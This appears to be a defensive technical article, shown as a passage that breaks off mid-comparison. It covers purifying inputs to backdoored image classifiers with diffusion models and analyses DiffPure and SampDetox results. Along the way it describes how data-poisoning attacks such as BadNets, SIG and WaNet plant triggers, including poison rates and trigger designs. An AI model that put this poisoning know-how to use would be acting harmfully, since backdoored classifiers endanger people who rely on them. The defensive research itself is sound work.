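# Removing Unknown Backdoor Triggers from Images with Diffusion Models

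## Backdoored classifiers and the diffusion models used to clean their inputs

An image classifier is a neural network that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list. A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes the classifier return a label chosen by an attacker when an image contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The classifier still labels ordinary images correctly. Most defences against backdoors work on the network or its training data. Purification instead changes every input image before classification, to disable any trigger while keeping the content recognisable. Since 2023, several research groups have tried to do this with diffusion models, which generate images from random noise step by step.

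Suppose a carmaker rents a traffic-sign classifier from a vendor. The carmaker sends in a photo of a sign and gets back one of 43 labels, and the classifier does very well in the carmaker's own tests. The carmaker does not know that the classifier labels any sign with a small chequered patch in one corner "speed limit 80", even a stop sign. Researchers routinely build such backdoored classifiers to study them. In *Black-box Backdoor Defense via Zero-shot Image Purification*, which introduced the ZIP defence, Shi, Du and colleagues (2023) trained one on GTSRB, a German benchmark with 43 classes of traffic sign. It labelled 96.53% of clean signs correctly and gave 99.99% of patched signs the target label.

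### How the backdoor gets in, and why the buyer is stuck with it

The method goes back to *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). The attacker copies a random share of the training images, pastes the trigger onto the copies, gives them a chosen label, and adds them to the training set. Training reduces the network's error on all the images, and the easiest way to fit the patched copies is to link the trigger to the chosen label and ignore the sign underneath. In a network for handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues found that some filters in the first layer had specialised in the trigger. The poisoned share can be small. Their digit attack worked with backdoored images making up 10% of the training set, and *SemPurify* (Yu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026) poisoned only 5%.

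Gu and colleagues also attacked a detector for American road signs, using stickers about the size of a Post-it note as triggers. Depending on the sticker, the backdoored network misclassified between 90.3% and 94.2% of marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean images was between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a network trained without a backdoor. They then put a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

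Their attack redirected only stop signs, whereas the carmaker's rented classifier gives every patched sign the same label, a design that *Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) calls all-to-one. Their victim also received the network's weights and could inspect them, which the carmaker cannot do.

The carmaker cannot inspect the model or its training data. Testing does not help much, because the test photos are clean and the backdoor is inactive on clean photos. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy sort defences by the stage at which they act. Filtering out poisoned samples before training requires the training set, changing the training procedure requires control over it, and cleaning up a finished model may require access to the model or trusted reference data. With query access alone, the carmaker can act only at inference, on each photo as it comes in. The vendor may have introduced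 the backdoor unknowingly, by collecting poisoned images from an unreliable source.

Defenses applied at inference can either detect triggered photos or purify them. A detector flags a suspicious photo so that the carmaker can discard it. That works for a photo archive, but a car approaching a junction still needs the sign's correct label. Other methods judge from a model's predictions whether the model as a whole has a backdoor, but a customer who believes the result can only reject the model. Purification aims to recover the correct label for the patched stop sign. The classifier keeps its backdoor, so every later photo has to go through the purifier too. Because the carmaker cannot tell which photos are triggered, a purifier that treats them all will also alter the clean ones.

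### What a trigger can look like

The simplest trigger is a small patch. BadNets is the name of both a paper and its attack, which *SampDetox* (Yang, Jia and colleagues, 2024) implements as a 3×3 black-and-white checkerboard in the lower right corner. PhysicalBA also uses a patch, but adds physical transformations to make the attack more robust. It directly counters defenses that shrink the image and pad the border. On GTSRB, Shi and colleagues found that the attack still worked on 100% of patched signs after this treatment.

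Other attacks spread the trigger over the whole image. Blended mixes a fixed picture into every pixel at low opacity. Yang and colleagues use a Hello Kitty cartoon, while Yu and colleagues use random noise at a blending rate of 0.2 in one version and a cartoon at 0.1 in another, called "Semantic Blended". SIG adds a sinusoidal signal, which appears as regular stripes. Barni, Kallas and Tondi designed it to work without changing any training label (*A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, 2019), so a person checking the poisoned images' labels would find nothing wrong.

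WaNet warps the image slightly with a fixed function, and this warp serves as the trigger in place of an added pattern. ISSBA uses steganography to hide a string of text in the pixels, which produces a different trigger for each image. BPP reduces the number of colour levels (quantisation) and dithers the result, a change that people tend to miss.

Because of these differences, a defender who searches the photo for a suspicious region can find a BadNets trigger but not a WaNet one.

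### Black-box, query-free and zero-shot

Papers on purification use "black-box" loosely, and it helps to separate three conditions that often appear together.

A defence is black-box if the defender cannot see the classifier's parameters or its training data. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy contrast this with white-box access, where the defender has the parameters, and gray-box access, where the defender has some of the parameters, validation data, or a surrogate model. In their definition, a black-box defender can only query the classifier, and the defence depends on both the input and the classifier's answer. Their black-box method, TRIM, divides the image into regions, repaints one candidate region at a time, sends each version to the classifier, and treats a changed label as evidence that the repainted region held the trigger. *Lite-BD* (2026) describes another black-box defence, which shrinks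 and re-enlarges the image, then queries the classifier to check whether the label has changed. If the label doesn't change in either of its two stages, the defence treats the image as trigger-free.

Both methods are black-box, but neither is query-free, because they use the classifier's predictions. ZIP and SampDetox, by contrast, are query-free and would process an image the same way whatever the classifier. Yang and colleagues note that two of the defences they compare against, Sancdifi and BDMAE, have to feed samples to the classifier repeatedly. A query-free purifier saves the carmaker extra calls to a paid service, but it cannot detect when it has failed.

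Shi and colleagues call a defence zero-shot if it needs no clean samples, poisoned samples or knowledge of the attack method in advance. This doesn't depend on whether the defence uses queries. TRIM, for example, needs no clean samples but makes many queries. Yu and colleagues exclude a defence called BDFirewall from the strict black-box setting because it needs a clean subset to calibrate its thresholds. That requirement actually makes BDFirewall not zero-shot, and their wording shows how the two terms get confused.

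### Counting successes

Nearly every result uses three percentages. Clean accuracy (CA) is the share of clean images that the classifier labels correctly after purification. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered images to which the classifier gives the attacker's target label. Poisoned accuracy (PA) is the share of triggered images to which it gives their true label after purification. A defender wants CA and PA high and ASR low.

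It is tempting to look at ASR alone, since stopping the attack is the whole idea. But a triggered image has more than two possible fates. Take 100 patched signs, none of which is really a "speed limit 80" sign, and two imaginary purifiers:

| | True label | Target label | Some other wrong label | ASR | PA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No purifier | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Purifier A | 88 | 3 | 9 | 3% | 88% |
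| Purifier B | 40 | 3 | 57 | 3% | 40% |

Both purifiers are equally good at disabling the trigger. But Purifier B also distorts the signs so badly that the classifier mistakes stop signs for roundabout signs and no-entry signs for roadworks signs. The attacker no longer controls the label, but these errors still endanger the car.

This happens with real defences. Yang and colleagues tested a variant of SampDetox that adds noise to the image but doesn't remove it. Against ISSBA on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photos in ten classes, the variant reduced ASR to 1.14%, with a PA of 37.35% and a CA of 57.10%. The full method, which also removes the noise, had an ASR of 1.60% and a PA of 86.51%. Ranking the two by ASR alone would favour the variant, even though it damages the images more.

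The figures should also be compared with a baseline. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder benchmark, Yang and colleagues report a CA of 53.95% after purification under the BadNets attack, but the same classifier reaches only 56.61% without a purifier. In the GTSRB experiment of Shi and colleagues, the baseline PA, measured without any defence, was 5.70% even though the attack almost never failed. This is probably because 5.70% of the test signs belonged to the target class, so the attacker's label was correct for them. On CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are equally large, the baseline PA is 10.00%.

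A second set of measures ignores the classifier and asks how closely the purified image matches the original, its fidelity:

- PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) compares the largest possible pixel value with the average squared pixel error, on a logarithmic scale in decibels. Higher is closer.
- SSIM (structural similarity index) compares brightness, contrast and structure in small windows that slide over both images. A score of 1 means that the images are identical.
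- LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) passes both images through a pretrained network and measures the distance between the features it computes. Lower is closer.

SSIM can also measure how conspicuous a trigger is. Yang and colleagues compare each clean image with its triggered version and define visibility as (1 − SSIM)/2, where 0 means no visible change. SIG averages 0.185, Blended 0.067, the BadNets patch 0.052 and WaNet 0.005. The patch scores below the Blended cartoon, although they class BadNets as a visible attack and Blended as invisible. SSIM averages over windows across the whole image, and a conspicuous nine-pixel mark leaves most of them unchanged.

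Fidelity scores are meaningful only alongside ASR and PA, because a purifier can score well without removing the trigger. If the output is compared with the triggered image, a purifier that changes nothing gets a perfect score. Yu and colleagues found a milder form of this problem with BDMAE, which looks for suspicious regions and repaints only those. BDMAE had the best PSNR and SSIM in most of their settings, but it let through an average of 40.32% of attacks on CIFAR-10 and 26.23% on GTSRB. When it misses the trigger, the output stays close to the input and still contains the trigger.

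### Adding noise and taking it away

The diffusion models in these defences mostly follow the two-part denoising diffusion probabilistic model (DDPM), which Ho, Jain and Abbeel published in 2020.

The forward process adds Gaussian noise (independent random values from a bell curve) to an image in many small steps. Let $x_0$ be the photo of the sign and $\beta_t$ a small number between 0 and 1 that sets how much noise enters at step $t$. Each step shrinks the current image a little and adds fresh noise $\epsilon$:

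$$x_t = \sqrt{1-\beta_t}\,x_{t-1} + \sqrt{\beta_t}\,\epsilon$$

Nobody has to carry out the steps one by one. Write $\alpha_t = 1-\beta_t$ and let $\bar\alpha_t$ be the product $\alpha_1\alpha_2\cdots\alpha_t$. After two steps the photo has the weight $\sqrt{\alpha_1\alpha_2}$, and the two doses of noise add up to a single Gaussian with variance $\alpha_2(1-\alpha_1) + (1-\alpha_2) = 1-\alpha_1\alpha_2$. The same pattern holds for any number of steps, which gives a formula that jumps straight to step $t$:

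$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

As $t$ grows, $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 towards 0. When $\bar\alpha_t = 0.81$, the photo has weight 0.9 and the noise about 0.44, and a person could still read the sign. When $\bar\alpha_t = 0.04$, the weights are 0.2 and 0.98, and the picture is mostly static. Almost nothing of the photo is left at the final step $T$, which is 1,000 in the experiments of Yang and colleagues. The patch is part of $x_0$, so it fades by the same factor as the sign. The noise level is the step at which noising stops.

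The reverse process runs the other way, and this is the half that a network has to learn. In training, one takes an image from a large collection, picks a random step $t$, adds a known dose of noise with the jump formula, and trains the network to predict that noise from $x_t$ and $t$. The training procedure penalises the squared difference between the predicted noise $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$ and the real one. Once the network can do this, rearranging the jump formula gives an estimate of the clean image from any noisy one:

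$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

At high noise levels this one-shot estimate is poor. Many different signs could have produced the same static, and a network trained on squared error will settle on something like their blurry average. DDPM therefore removes only a little of the predicted noise, rescales the image, and asks the network again. One reverse step is

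$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(x_t - \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\right) + \sigma_t z, \qquad \sigma_t^2 = \frac{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\beta_t$$

where $z$ is fresh Gaussian noise, set to zero at the last step. Because of $z$, purifying the same photo twice gives two slightly different results.

A diffusion model generates a new image by starting from pure noise at step $T$ and working back to step 0, but it can also clean an existing image by starting from an intermediate step. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo et al., 2022) introduced this method as DiffPure, which adds noise to the input up to a chosen step, runs the reverse process from there, and passes the result to the classifier. DiffPure was designed to remove adversarial perturbations, which are small changes that an attacker computes to fool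 a network that has no backdoor. The reasoning was that noise smooths away small local structures before it destroys the content. Backdoor defences such as SampDetox adopted the method to remove triggers, which can be much larger than these perturbations.

Every reverse step is one full pass through a big network, which makes the procedure slow. The usual remedy is the denoising diffusion implicit model, DDIM, by Song, Meng and Ermon. It keeps the trained network and changes only the sampling. At step $t$ it computes the estimate $\hat{x}_0$ and then puts the image back at a lower noise level $s$, reusing the predicted noise. In its simplest form, without any fresh noise, the step reads

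$$x_s = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_s}\,\hat{x}_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_s}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$$

This formula does not require $s$ to be $t-1$, so the sampler can skip steps. Yang and colleagues set their "speed-up pace" to 20. If that is the length of each jump, a reverse run of 120 steps takes about six passes through the network.

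## Why noising and regenerating an image might erase a trigger

DiffPure is the simplest form of diffusion purification. Nie and colleagues designed it to defend against adversarial perturbations, and their argument for why it works does not necessarily apply to backdoor triggers.

An attacker usually computes an adversarial perturbation for one photo and a network that has already been trained. The perturbation works only because it shifts many pixels in just the right directions. A backdoored network, by contrast, has learned its trigger from many training images. *Mask and Restore* (Sun, Pang and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced BDMAE, adds triggers to 10% of the training images, which is 5,000 images for CIFAR-10. After that much training, a network may recognise the trigger on any background, and perhaps even when the trigger is damaged. A trigger can also be far more conspicuous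 than a perturbation, like the yellow Post-it on the stop sign.

For DiffPure to work on the carmaker's patched stop sign, four things have to be true, at least roughly:

1. Noise brings the clean and the triggered version of the photo together.
2. The denoiser restores only what resembles its training images, so it does not put the trigger back.
3. Enough of the true content survives the noise for the denoiser to restore it.
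4. The classifier ignores whatever is left of the trigger.

Noising and regenerating an image can still erase the trigger when one premise is weak, if another is strong enough. If noise hid the patch completely, the denoiser would have nothing to restore. If the classifier did not respond to damaged patches, damaging the patch would be enough.

### How quickly noise hides a patch

The theory behind these defences is mostly about the effect of noise. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how different two probability distributions are. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as samples from them become easier to tell apart.

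Nie and colleagues compare the distribution of clean images with that of adversarially perturbed ones. They prove that the KL divergence between the two falls continuously during the forward process, unless the distributions are already the same. Yang and colleagues give a step-by-step version for triggers. If $P_t$ is the distribution of a clean image after $t$ steps of noise, and $Q_t$ that of its triggered version, then

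$$KL(P_{t+1}\,\|\,Q_{t+1}) \le KL(P_t\,\|\,Q_t)$$

Both groups infer that enough noise will bring the divergence below any limit the defender cares to set.

The theorem is correct but weak. Adding the same random noise to any two images never makes them easier to tell apart. A stop sign and a no-entry sign also converge under noise, so the theorem does not show that noise erases triggers in particular. It also doesn't give the rate of convergence, which a defender would need to choose when to stop adding noise.

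For a single photo, the rate is easy to work out. Let $p$ be the change that the trigger makes to the photo, written as a list of differences in pixel values, and $\|p\|$ its length (the square root of the sum of the squared differences). By the jump formula, the noised clean photo is a Gaussian cloud centred on $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0$, and the noised triggered photo is an equally wide cloud centred on $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,(x_0+p)$. The distance between the centres, in units of the noise's standard deviation, is

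$$d = \|p\|\,\sqrt{\frac{\bar\alpha_t}{1-\bar\alpha_t}}$$

and the KL divergence between the two clouds is exactly $d^2/2$.

A 3×3 patch on a colour photo covers nine pixels with three colour values each, or 27 values in total. If the photo's values run from −1 to 1 and the patch changes all 27 by 1, as it would by turning mid-grey pixels black or white, then $\|p\| = \sqrt{27} \approx 5.2$. In the standard linear schedule, $\beta_t$ rises from 0.0001 to 0.02 over 1,000 steps. The figures in the table below are calculated from these assumptions and do not come from either paper. The last column applies to a hypothetical observer who has both versions of the photo and must guess which one lies under the noise.

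| Noise level $t$ | Weight of the photo, $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ | Separation $d$ | KL divergence | Observer's wrong guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.997 | 68 | 2,327 | practically none |
| 120 | 0.93 | 13 | 81 | about 1 in 10 billion |
| 250 | 0.72 | 5.5 | 15 | 0.3% |
| 570 | 0.19 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 31% |

The divergence falls at every step, as the theorem requires. But at step 250, when the noise has almost the same weight as the photo, the observer is still right 99.7% of the time. The separation doesn't reach 1 until near step 570, when the picture is mostly static and the sign is nearly gone too.

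These figures overstate the problem in one respect, because they compare two versions of the same known photo. A denoiser has no copy of the original, so its task is closer to the comparison Nie and colleagues made between the populations of all clean photos and all altered ones. The divergence between those populations can be much smaller, and it never exceeds the average over the pairs, so $d^2/2$ is only an upper bound. If many clean signs already had chequered corners, for example, the two populations would overlap heavily even without noise. When $d$ is large, the theorem does not guarantee that the patch is hidden at the noise levels where the sign is still legible, but this does not prove that anyone could spot the patch without the original photo.

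DiffPure's own results suggest that the method works by removing the change during the reverse process, not by hiding it under noise. In one example, Nie and colleagues let the attacker shift every colour value by up to 16/255 of the full range, then purified the images at a noise level equivalent to about step 300. On a 256×256 colour photo, such a perturbation can have a length of 56, more than ten times that of the patch, because it adds up small shifts in nearly 200,000 values. By the same arithmetic, its separation at step 300 can be as high as 45. An ideal observer could therefore still have detected the perturbation under the noise. Yet the purified images matched the clean ones, so the reverse process must have removed it.

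### What the denoiser puts back

Yang and colleagues assume that the diffusion model's training images contained no triggers. That assumption alone does not support their inference that denoising will restore the original image without its trigger. The network learned to predict the noise in a picture, but the patch is part of $x_0$, just like the sign. A denoiser that worked perfectly on every conceivable picture would restore the patch along with everything else.

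The network can drop the patch because many clean images are compatible with any one noisy picture, and its estimate leans towards those that resemble its training data. As a simplified example of how strong this effect must be, suppose that an ideal denoiser has only two candidates, the stop sign with the patch and the same sign without it. When the patch is present, a typical noisy picture favours the patched candidate by a factor of $e^{d^2/2}$. The denoiser will remove the patch only if plain signs outnumbered patched ones by more than this factor in its training distribution.

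For the patch in the table, this factor is about 3 million at step 250 and about $10^{35}$ at step 120. The patch changes 27 values, so the factor per value is only about 1.7 at step 250 and about 20 at step 120. Neighbouring pixels in photos tend to be similar, so a tight black-and-white chequerboard in the corner of an otherwise smooth picture could plausibly be that improbable. At step 20, however, the factor is around $10^{37}$ for each value, and an ideal denoiser would almost certainly keep the patch.

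Noise weakens the evidence that the patch was there, and the denoiser's learned tendency to produce ordinary-looking images has to override the evidence that remains. If the noise is low enough to leave the sign readable, the denoiser has to do more of the removal than the noise does. The defence therefore depends on how well that learned tendency fits the photo. A trigger that looks like normal image content may survive, and an unfamiliar kind of photo may lose real content. Both problems have caused failures in experiments.

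The calculation is idealised. Real denoisers are neural networks that make errors, and nobody can read off the odds that a particular model assigns to a patched stop sign, so one has to run the model to find out whether it removes a given trigger.

### Whether the sign survives

The idea that noise destroys small local structures before it destroys the content seems reasonable for a stop sign, because its shape and colour fill much of the photo.

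This argument is less convincing for other signs. A "speed limit 30" sign differs from a "speed limit 80" sign in a few strokes of one digit, and on a 32×32 photo those strokes may cover no more pixels than the patch does. If the strokes and the patch change the pixel values by the same amount, they have the same separation $d$ at every step, so noise hides the digit as fast as it hides the trigger. Both digits look normal, so the denoiser's training does not determine which one it restores, and it may redraw the 3 as an 8.

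A second theorem by Nie and colleagues limits how far the purified image can stray from the clean one. In the notation used so far, and with high probability, the distance is at most

$$\|p\| \;+\; C_\delta\sqrt{\frac{1-\bar\alpha_t}{\bar\alpha_t}} \;+\; \frac{C_s}{2}\ln\frac{1}{\bar\alpha_t}$$

Here $C_\delta$ depends on the number of pixel values and on how certain the bound should be, and $C_s$ is an upper limit on the size of the denoiser's corrections. The last two terms grow with the noise level. Nie and colleagues therefore conclude that $t$ must be large enough to wash out the perturbation but small enough to protect the content, with the best value somewhere in between. Song (2024), in *MimicDiffusion*, describes earlier diffusion purifiers as depending on finding such a value.

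The theorem supports only half of that conclusion. It confirms that more noise puts the content at greater risk, but the carmaker has to find out where to stop by measurement. The bound contains the full length of the perturbation at every noise level and is smallest at $t = 0$, where the purifier does nothing, so a defender who minimised it would never purify anything. It is also loose. For a 32×32 colour image and 95% certainty, $C_\delta$ is about 81, and at step 120 the middle term alone allows an error of 33, which is more than six times the length of the patch and could change the sign in the image.

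### How the classifier reads the remains

The backdoor fails only if the classifier stops responding to the trigger, which can happen while the trigger is still easy to see. The theorems do not cover this because they do not involve the classifier.

Yang and colleagues mixed random noise into triggered CIFAR-10 images until the predicted label changed. In one example with a BadNets patch, the label changed when noise made up 7.5% of the mixture, and a person could still see both the patch and the object. With the striped SIG trigger on the same picture, the label didn't change until noise reached 43.2%. The new label may also be wrong, and these figures don't cover the reverse process. If the denoiser treats the patch as part of the image's content, it will remove the noise from the patch and may make it effective again.

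Sun and colleagues got a less encouraging result with a 2×2 coloured patch on the same benchmark. Weak Gaussian noise did not lower ASR. Strong noise did, but it reduced clean accuracy more than they considered acceptable.

Their experiments with blurring show how hard it is to predict a classifier's response from the size of the trigger. Before any defence, a single coloured pixel and a 3×3 white patch both controlled their CIFAR-10 classifiers almost perfectly. After a weak blur, the single pixel still had an ASR of 99.4%, while the white patch's ASR had fallen to 25.2%. This blur softens only the edges of the patch and leaves its centre as white as before, so perhaps the classifier had learned to respond to the sharp outline. A defender without access to the classifier could not have known in advance that the larger trigger would be more fragile.

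Partial removal also gives mixed results. Sun and colleagues warn that a classifier may still predict the target label when only parts of a complex trigger remain. But in their example of a dog photo with a trigger made of coloured lines, BDMAE removed the red line and missed the blue one, and the classifier correctly recognised the dog.

### An early trial on backdoored classifiers

Sun and colleagues also tested DiffPure against backdoors to compare it with BDMAE. They used the code that Nie's group released and a public OpenAI diffusion model for 256×256 images. CIFAR-10 and GTSRB images are 32×32, so they enlarged each one to fit the model and shrank the result afterwards. They ran the reverse process both with DDPM steps and with a solver for the continuous-time version. Because sampling was slow, they tested DiffPure on only 500 images.

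The CIFAR-10 triggers in the patch experiments ranged from a single pixel to a 3×3 square. Without a defence, the attack succeeded on 99.0% of triggered images. DiffPure reduced this to 16.2% with the DDPM steps and 15.6% with the solver. The two samplers performed about equally well, since chance can move these percentages by a point or two with 500 images. The larger version of BDMAE reduced the attack success rate to 0.7%.

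DiffPure therefore stopped roughly five attacks in six, using a model that nobody had trained to recognise triggers. For the carmaker, an attack that still worked on one patched sign in six would succeed far too often. According to Sun and colleagues, the remaining attacks succeeded because Nie's group built DiffPure for imperceptible perturbations, and visible triggers are hard to remove completely with diffusion sampling.

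DiffPure also did poorly on clean images. Sun and colleagues suggest that the reverse process changes content the classifier needs, and their examples support this. On VGGFace2, a face-recognition benchmark, it altered expressions and the facial features that distinguish one person from another. On traffic signs, it sometimes failed to restore the digits but left the trigger in place, so the denoiser does not reliably preserve the sign better than the trigger. Sun and colleagues found that these changes were more severe in low-resolution images.

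The enlargement may explain part of this. When a photo grows from 32 to 256 pixels a side, each original pixel becomes a block of 64, and every pixel in the block receives its own random noise. Most of that noise cancels out when averaged over the block. In the formula for $d$, the 3×3 patch becomes a 24×24 patch with eight times the length, so its separation at step 250 rises from 5.5 to about 44. The separation of the digits' strokes grows by the same factor, which ought to protect them. But an enlarged thumbnail is blurrier than the photos that a 256×256 model normally learns from, so the denoiser may add detail that the original lacked.

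This is one trial by a group with a competing method, and BDMAE had advantages over DiffPure because it uses the classifier's predictions and was built for the small local triggers that dominated the group's tests. Sun and colleagues also say only that they added "a small amount" of noise. More noise might have removed the remaining triggers or damaged more digits and faces.

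## How the noise level trades trigger removal against image content

The carmaker has to choose a noise level without having seen a trigger. While developing SampDetox, Yang and colleagues first measured how much noise different triggers withstand. They then varied the purifier's noise level and recorded the effect on triggered and clean photos.

### How much noise a trigger withstands

The first study covered ten attacks on CIFAR-10, with 200 triggered photos for each. Yang and colleagues compared each photo's visibility score, $(1-\text{SSIM})/2$, with its robustness, the noise share $\eta$ at which the backdoored classifier stops giving the target label. They mixed the triggered photo $x_p$ with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ as follows:

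$$x_m = (1-\eta)\,x_p + \eta\,\epsilon$$

Yang and colleagues observed from a scatter plot of the scores that no trigger was both faint and hard to destroy with noise. Every trigger with a visibility below 0.13 had a robustness below 0.18.

The rule has at least one small exception. Among the 30 example photos that Yang and colleagues print with their scores, one has a visibility of 0.102 and a robustness of 0.182. The seven most robust examples fit the rule, with robustness between 0.233 and 0.430 and visibility of at least 0.131.

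The conspicuous BadNets checkerboard falls far below the limit of 0.13 because SSIM is averaged over the whole photo. Its visibility of 0.052 corresponds to an average SSIM of about 0.90. The average would be this high if the patch overlapped a tenth of the windows and reduced their SSIM from 1 to 0, while the rest stayed at 1. On a larger photo, the same patch would overlap a smaller share of the windows, so its visibility would be even lower.

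The score depends on more than the trigger pattern. Label Consistent (LC), an attack that leaves the training labels unchanged, uses the same checkerboard but averages 0.121. LC also makes adversarial changes to its images, which may explain the difference.

An attacker who knew the rule would try to build a trigger that is both faint and robust. Yang and colleagues tried this with WaNet's warp, adding noise during training so that the classifier would learn to recognise the warp through noise. Without any defence, the ASR fell from 91.05% to 87.36% at a noise setting of 0.1, 52.53% at 0.2 and 1.36% at 0.3. SampDetox reduced the ASR at 0.1 to 5.22%. This suggests that a classifier struggles to learn a faint warp under noise. It doesn't rule out a better attack, because Yang and colleagues kept the existing warp and did not search for a pattern that survives denoising.

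### How strong the noise is at a given step

Yang and colleagues recommend 20 steps of noise for the whole photo, and up to 120 in a second stage for regions that look suspicious. The amount of noise these steps add also depends on the noise schedule, which determines how the noise varies over the process (*Noise schedules considered harmful*, 2024).

SampDetox uses the cosine schedule. Nichol and Dhariwal introduced it in *Improved Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2021) because the linear schedule worked well on large images but less well at 64×64 and 32×32. It sets the remaining share of the photo directly:

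$$\bar\alpha_t = \frac{f(t)}{f(0)}, \qquad f(t) = \cos^2\!\left(\frac{t/T + 0.008}{1.008}\cdot\frac{\pi}{2}\right)$$

With $T = 1{,}000$ and pixel values between −1 and 1, the noise under the cosine schedule has a standard deviation of 0.042 at step 20 and 0.20 at step 120, or about 5 and 25 levels on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. The linear schedule would give roughly twice as much noise, with standard deviations of about 0.08 and 0.38.

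At step 20, the 3×3 patch from the earlier example has a separation $d$ of about 124 under the cosine schedule and 68 under the linear one. Noise this weak hides practically nothing, so the trigger has to fail later, during denoising or in the classifier.

The robustness scores support the same conclusion if both experiments used the same pixel scale. Step 20 would then correspond to a noise share of about 4%, and even the least robust of the 30 printed examples kept its target label until the noise share reached 4.5%.

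### What extra noise gains and costs

To find a good setting, Yang and colleagues varied the number of steps with the second stage switched off. They averaged the results over the five attacks they class as invisible: Blended, WaNet, ISSBA, BPP and Low Frequency (LF), which uses a smooth, optimised pattern. Without a defence, these attacks average an ASR of 96.88% and a CA of 92.77%. The noise column below is calculated from the cosine schedule.

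| Steps | Noise (brightness levels) | CA | PA | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.0 | 92.07% | 62.48% | 27.58% |
| 10 | 3.2 | 91.22% | 78.69% | 12.96% |
| 15 | 4.3 | 90.92% | 86.35% | 5.39% |
| 20 | 5.3 | 90.65% | 86.43% | 1.73% |
| 25 | 6.4 | 88.26% | 85.13% | 1.80% |
| 30 | 7.4 | 86.77% | 84.56% | 1.71% |
| 35 | 8.4 | 84.91% | 83.78% | 1.75% |
| 40 | 9.4 | 82.30% | 83.01% | 1.72% |

Going from 5 to 20 steps lowers ASR by almost 26 points and CA by only 1.4 points. Going from 20 to 40 steps leaves ASR unchanged but lowers CA by another 8.4 points. PA peaks at 20 steps and then declines.

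The last 1.7% probably has little to do with the triggers. At step 20, the classifier mislabels 13.57% of the triggered photos. If these errors were spread evenly across the nine wrong classes, about 1.5% of the photos would get the target label by accident. More noise cannot prevent these errors and may cause more by damaging the photos.

The carmaker could not produce this table, because the PA and ASR columns require triggered photos. Yang and colleagues chose 20 steps after seeing results for these attacks, which also appear in their main evaluation. The carmaker could instead measure CA on its own labelled photos and raise the noise until CA began to fall. That rule would have given roughly the right setting in this sweep, but only because these triggers stop working before the photos lose much content.

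The loss in CA also depends on which image features the classifier uses. Yang and colleagues tested SampDetox on the Describable Textures Dataset, where the labels depend on fine detail. Under the BadNets attack, purification lowered CA from 65.42% to 57.46%, a loss of 8 points, compared with 2.4 points on CIFAR-10.

### Where weak noise fails

Weak noise cannot remove some of the invisible triggers, but averages over the invisible attacks do not show this. In a separate experiment, Yang and colleagues tested all ten attacks with parts of SampDetox switched off. The "noise only" variant adds the noise of both stages and never removes it. The "first stage" variant adds weak noise to the whole photo and denoises it, but skips the second stage. The table lists the attacks from least to most visible. It includes two attacks not yet described. Dynamic generates a different trigger for each photo,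 and TrojanNN uses a picture of a white apple.

| Attack | Visibility | Noise only: CA | Noise only: ASR | First stage: CA | First stage: PA | First stage: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LF | 0.005 | 56.12% | 2.55% | 89.43% | 87.50% | 3.02% |
| WaNet | 0.005 | 57.71% | 5.38% | 89.43% | 88.91% | 5.60% |
| ISSBA | 0.006 | 57.10% | 1.14% | 90.92% | 86.50% | 1.61% |
| BPP | 0.009 | 58.40% | 5.75% | 89.09% | 84.84% | 6.15% |
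| BadNets | 0.052 | 56.25% | 3.93% | 90.12% | 88.15% | 6.61% |
| Blended | 0.067 | 59.42% | 1.53% | 88.65% | 86.65% | 1.86% |
| Dynamic | 0.098 | 56.26% | 1.09% | 87.58% | 85.62% | 3.82% |
| LC | 0.121 | 47.75% | 1.07% | 81.50% | 61.45% | 34.75% |
| TrojanNN | 0.137 | 58.03% | 5.68% | 92.54% | 35.51% | 46.86% |
| SIG | 0.185 | 51.81% | 15.89% | 83.10% | 9.48% | 92.33% |

Denoising recovers most of the accuracy lost to noise. Under the Blended attack, CA is 59.42% with noise only and 88.65% after the first stage. This comparison slightly overstates the benefit of denoising, since the noise-only variant also includes the second stage's strong noise. But the full method, which adds and removes noise in both stages, reaches 90.23%.

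The denoiser also helps remove triggers. Yang and colleagues tested plain noise alone as a defence. It lowered CA under the Blended attack to 71.14% and still let through 25.78% of the attacks. The first stage let through 1.86% and did far less damage to clean photos.

The first stage works surprisingly well against BadNets. It reduced ASR from 99.97% to 6.61% at step 20, where an ideal denoiser would almost certainly keep the patch. A real denoiser makes errors, and these may damage the checkerboard enough that the classifier no longer recognises it.

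Below a visibility of 0.1, the score is a poor predictor of how many attacks survive, since WaNet and BPP survive more often than the more visible Blended. Above 0.1, survival rises steeply. LC still works on about a third of photos, although its average visibility is under the limit of 0.13. The limit applies to single photos, so some LC photos may exceed it, but a defender could not rely on the average.

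SampDetox's first stage has little effect on SIG. ASR falls only from 98.50% to 92.33%, and PA stays near its 10% baseline. SIG's broad stripes change gradually from pixel to pixel, much like shading in an ordinary photo, which may be why the denoiser doesn't remove them. Plain noise also failed, leaving ASR at 91.34% and lowering CA to 60.43%. SampDetox's second stage is designed for triggers like SIG.

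### Two sets of results that should agree

The first-stage results for the five invisible attacks should match the sweep at 20 steps, because both describe the same defence on the same benchmark with the recommended setting. They don't match:

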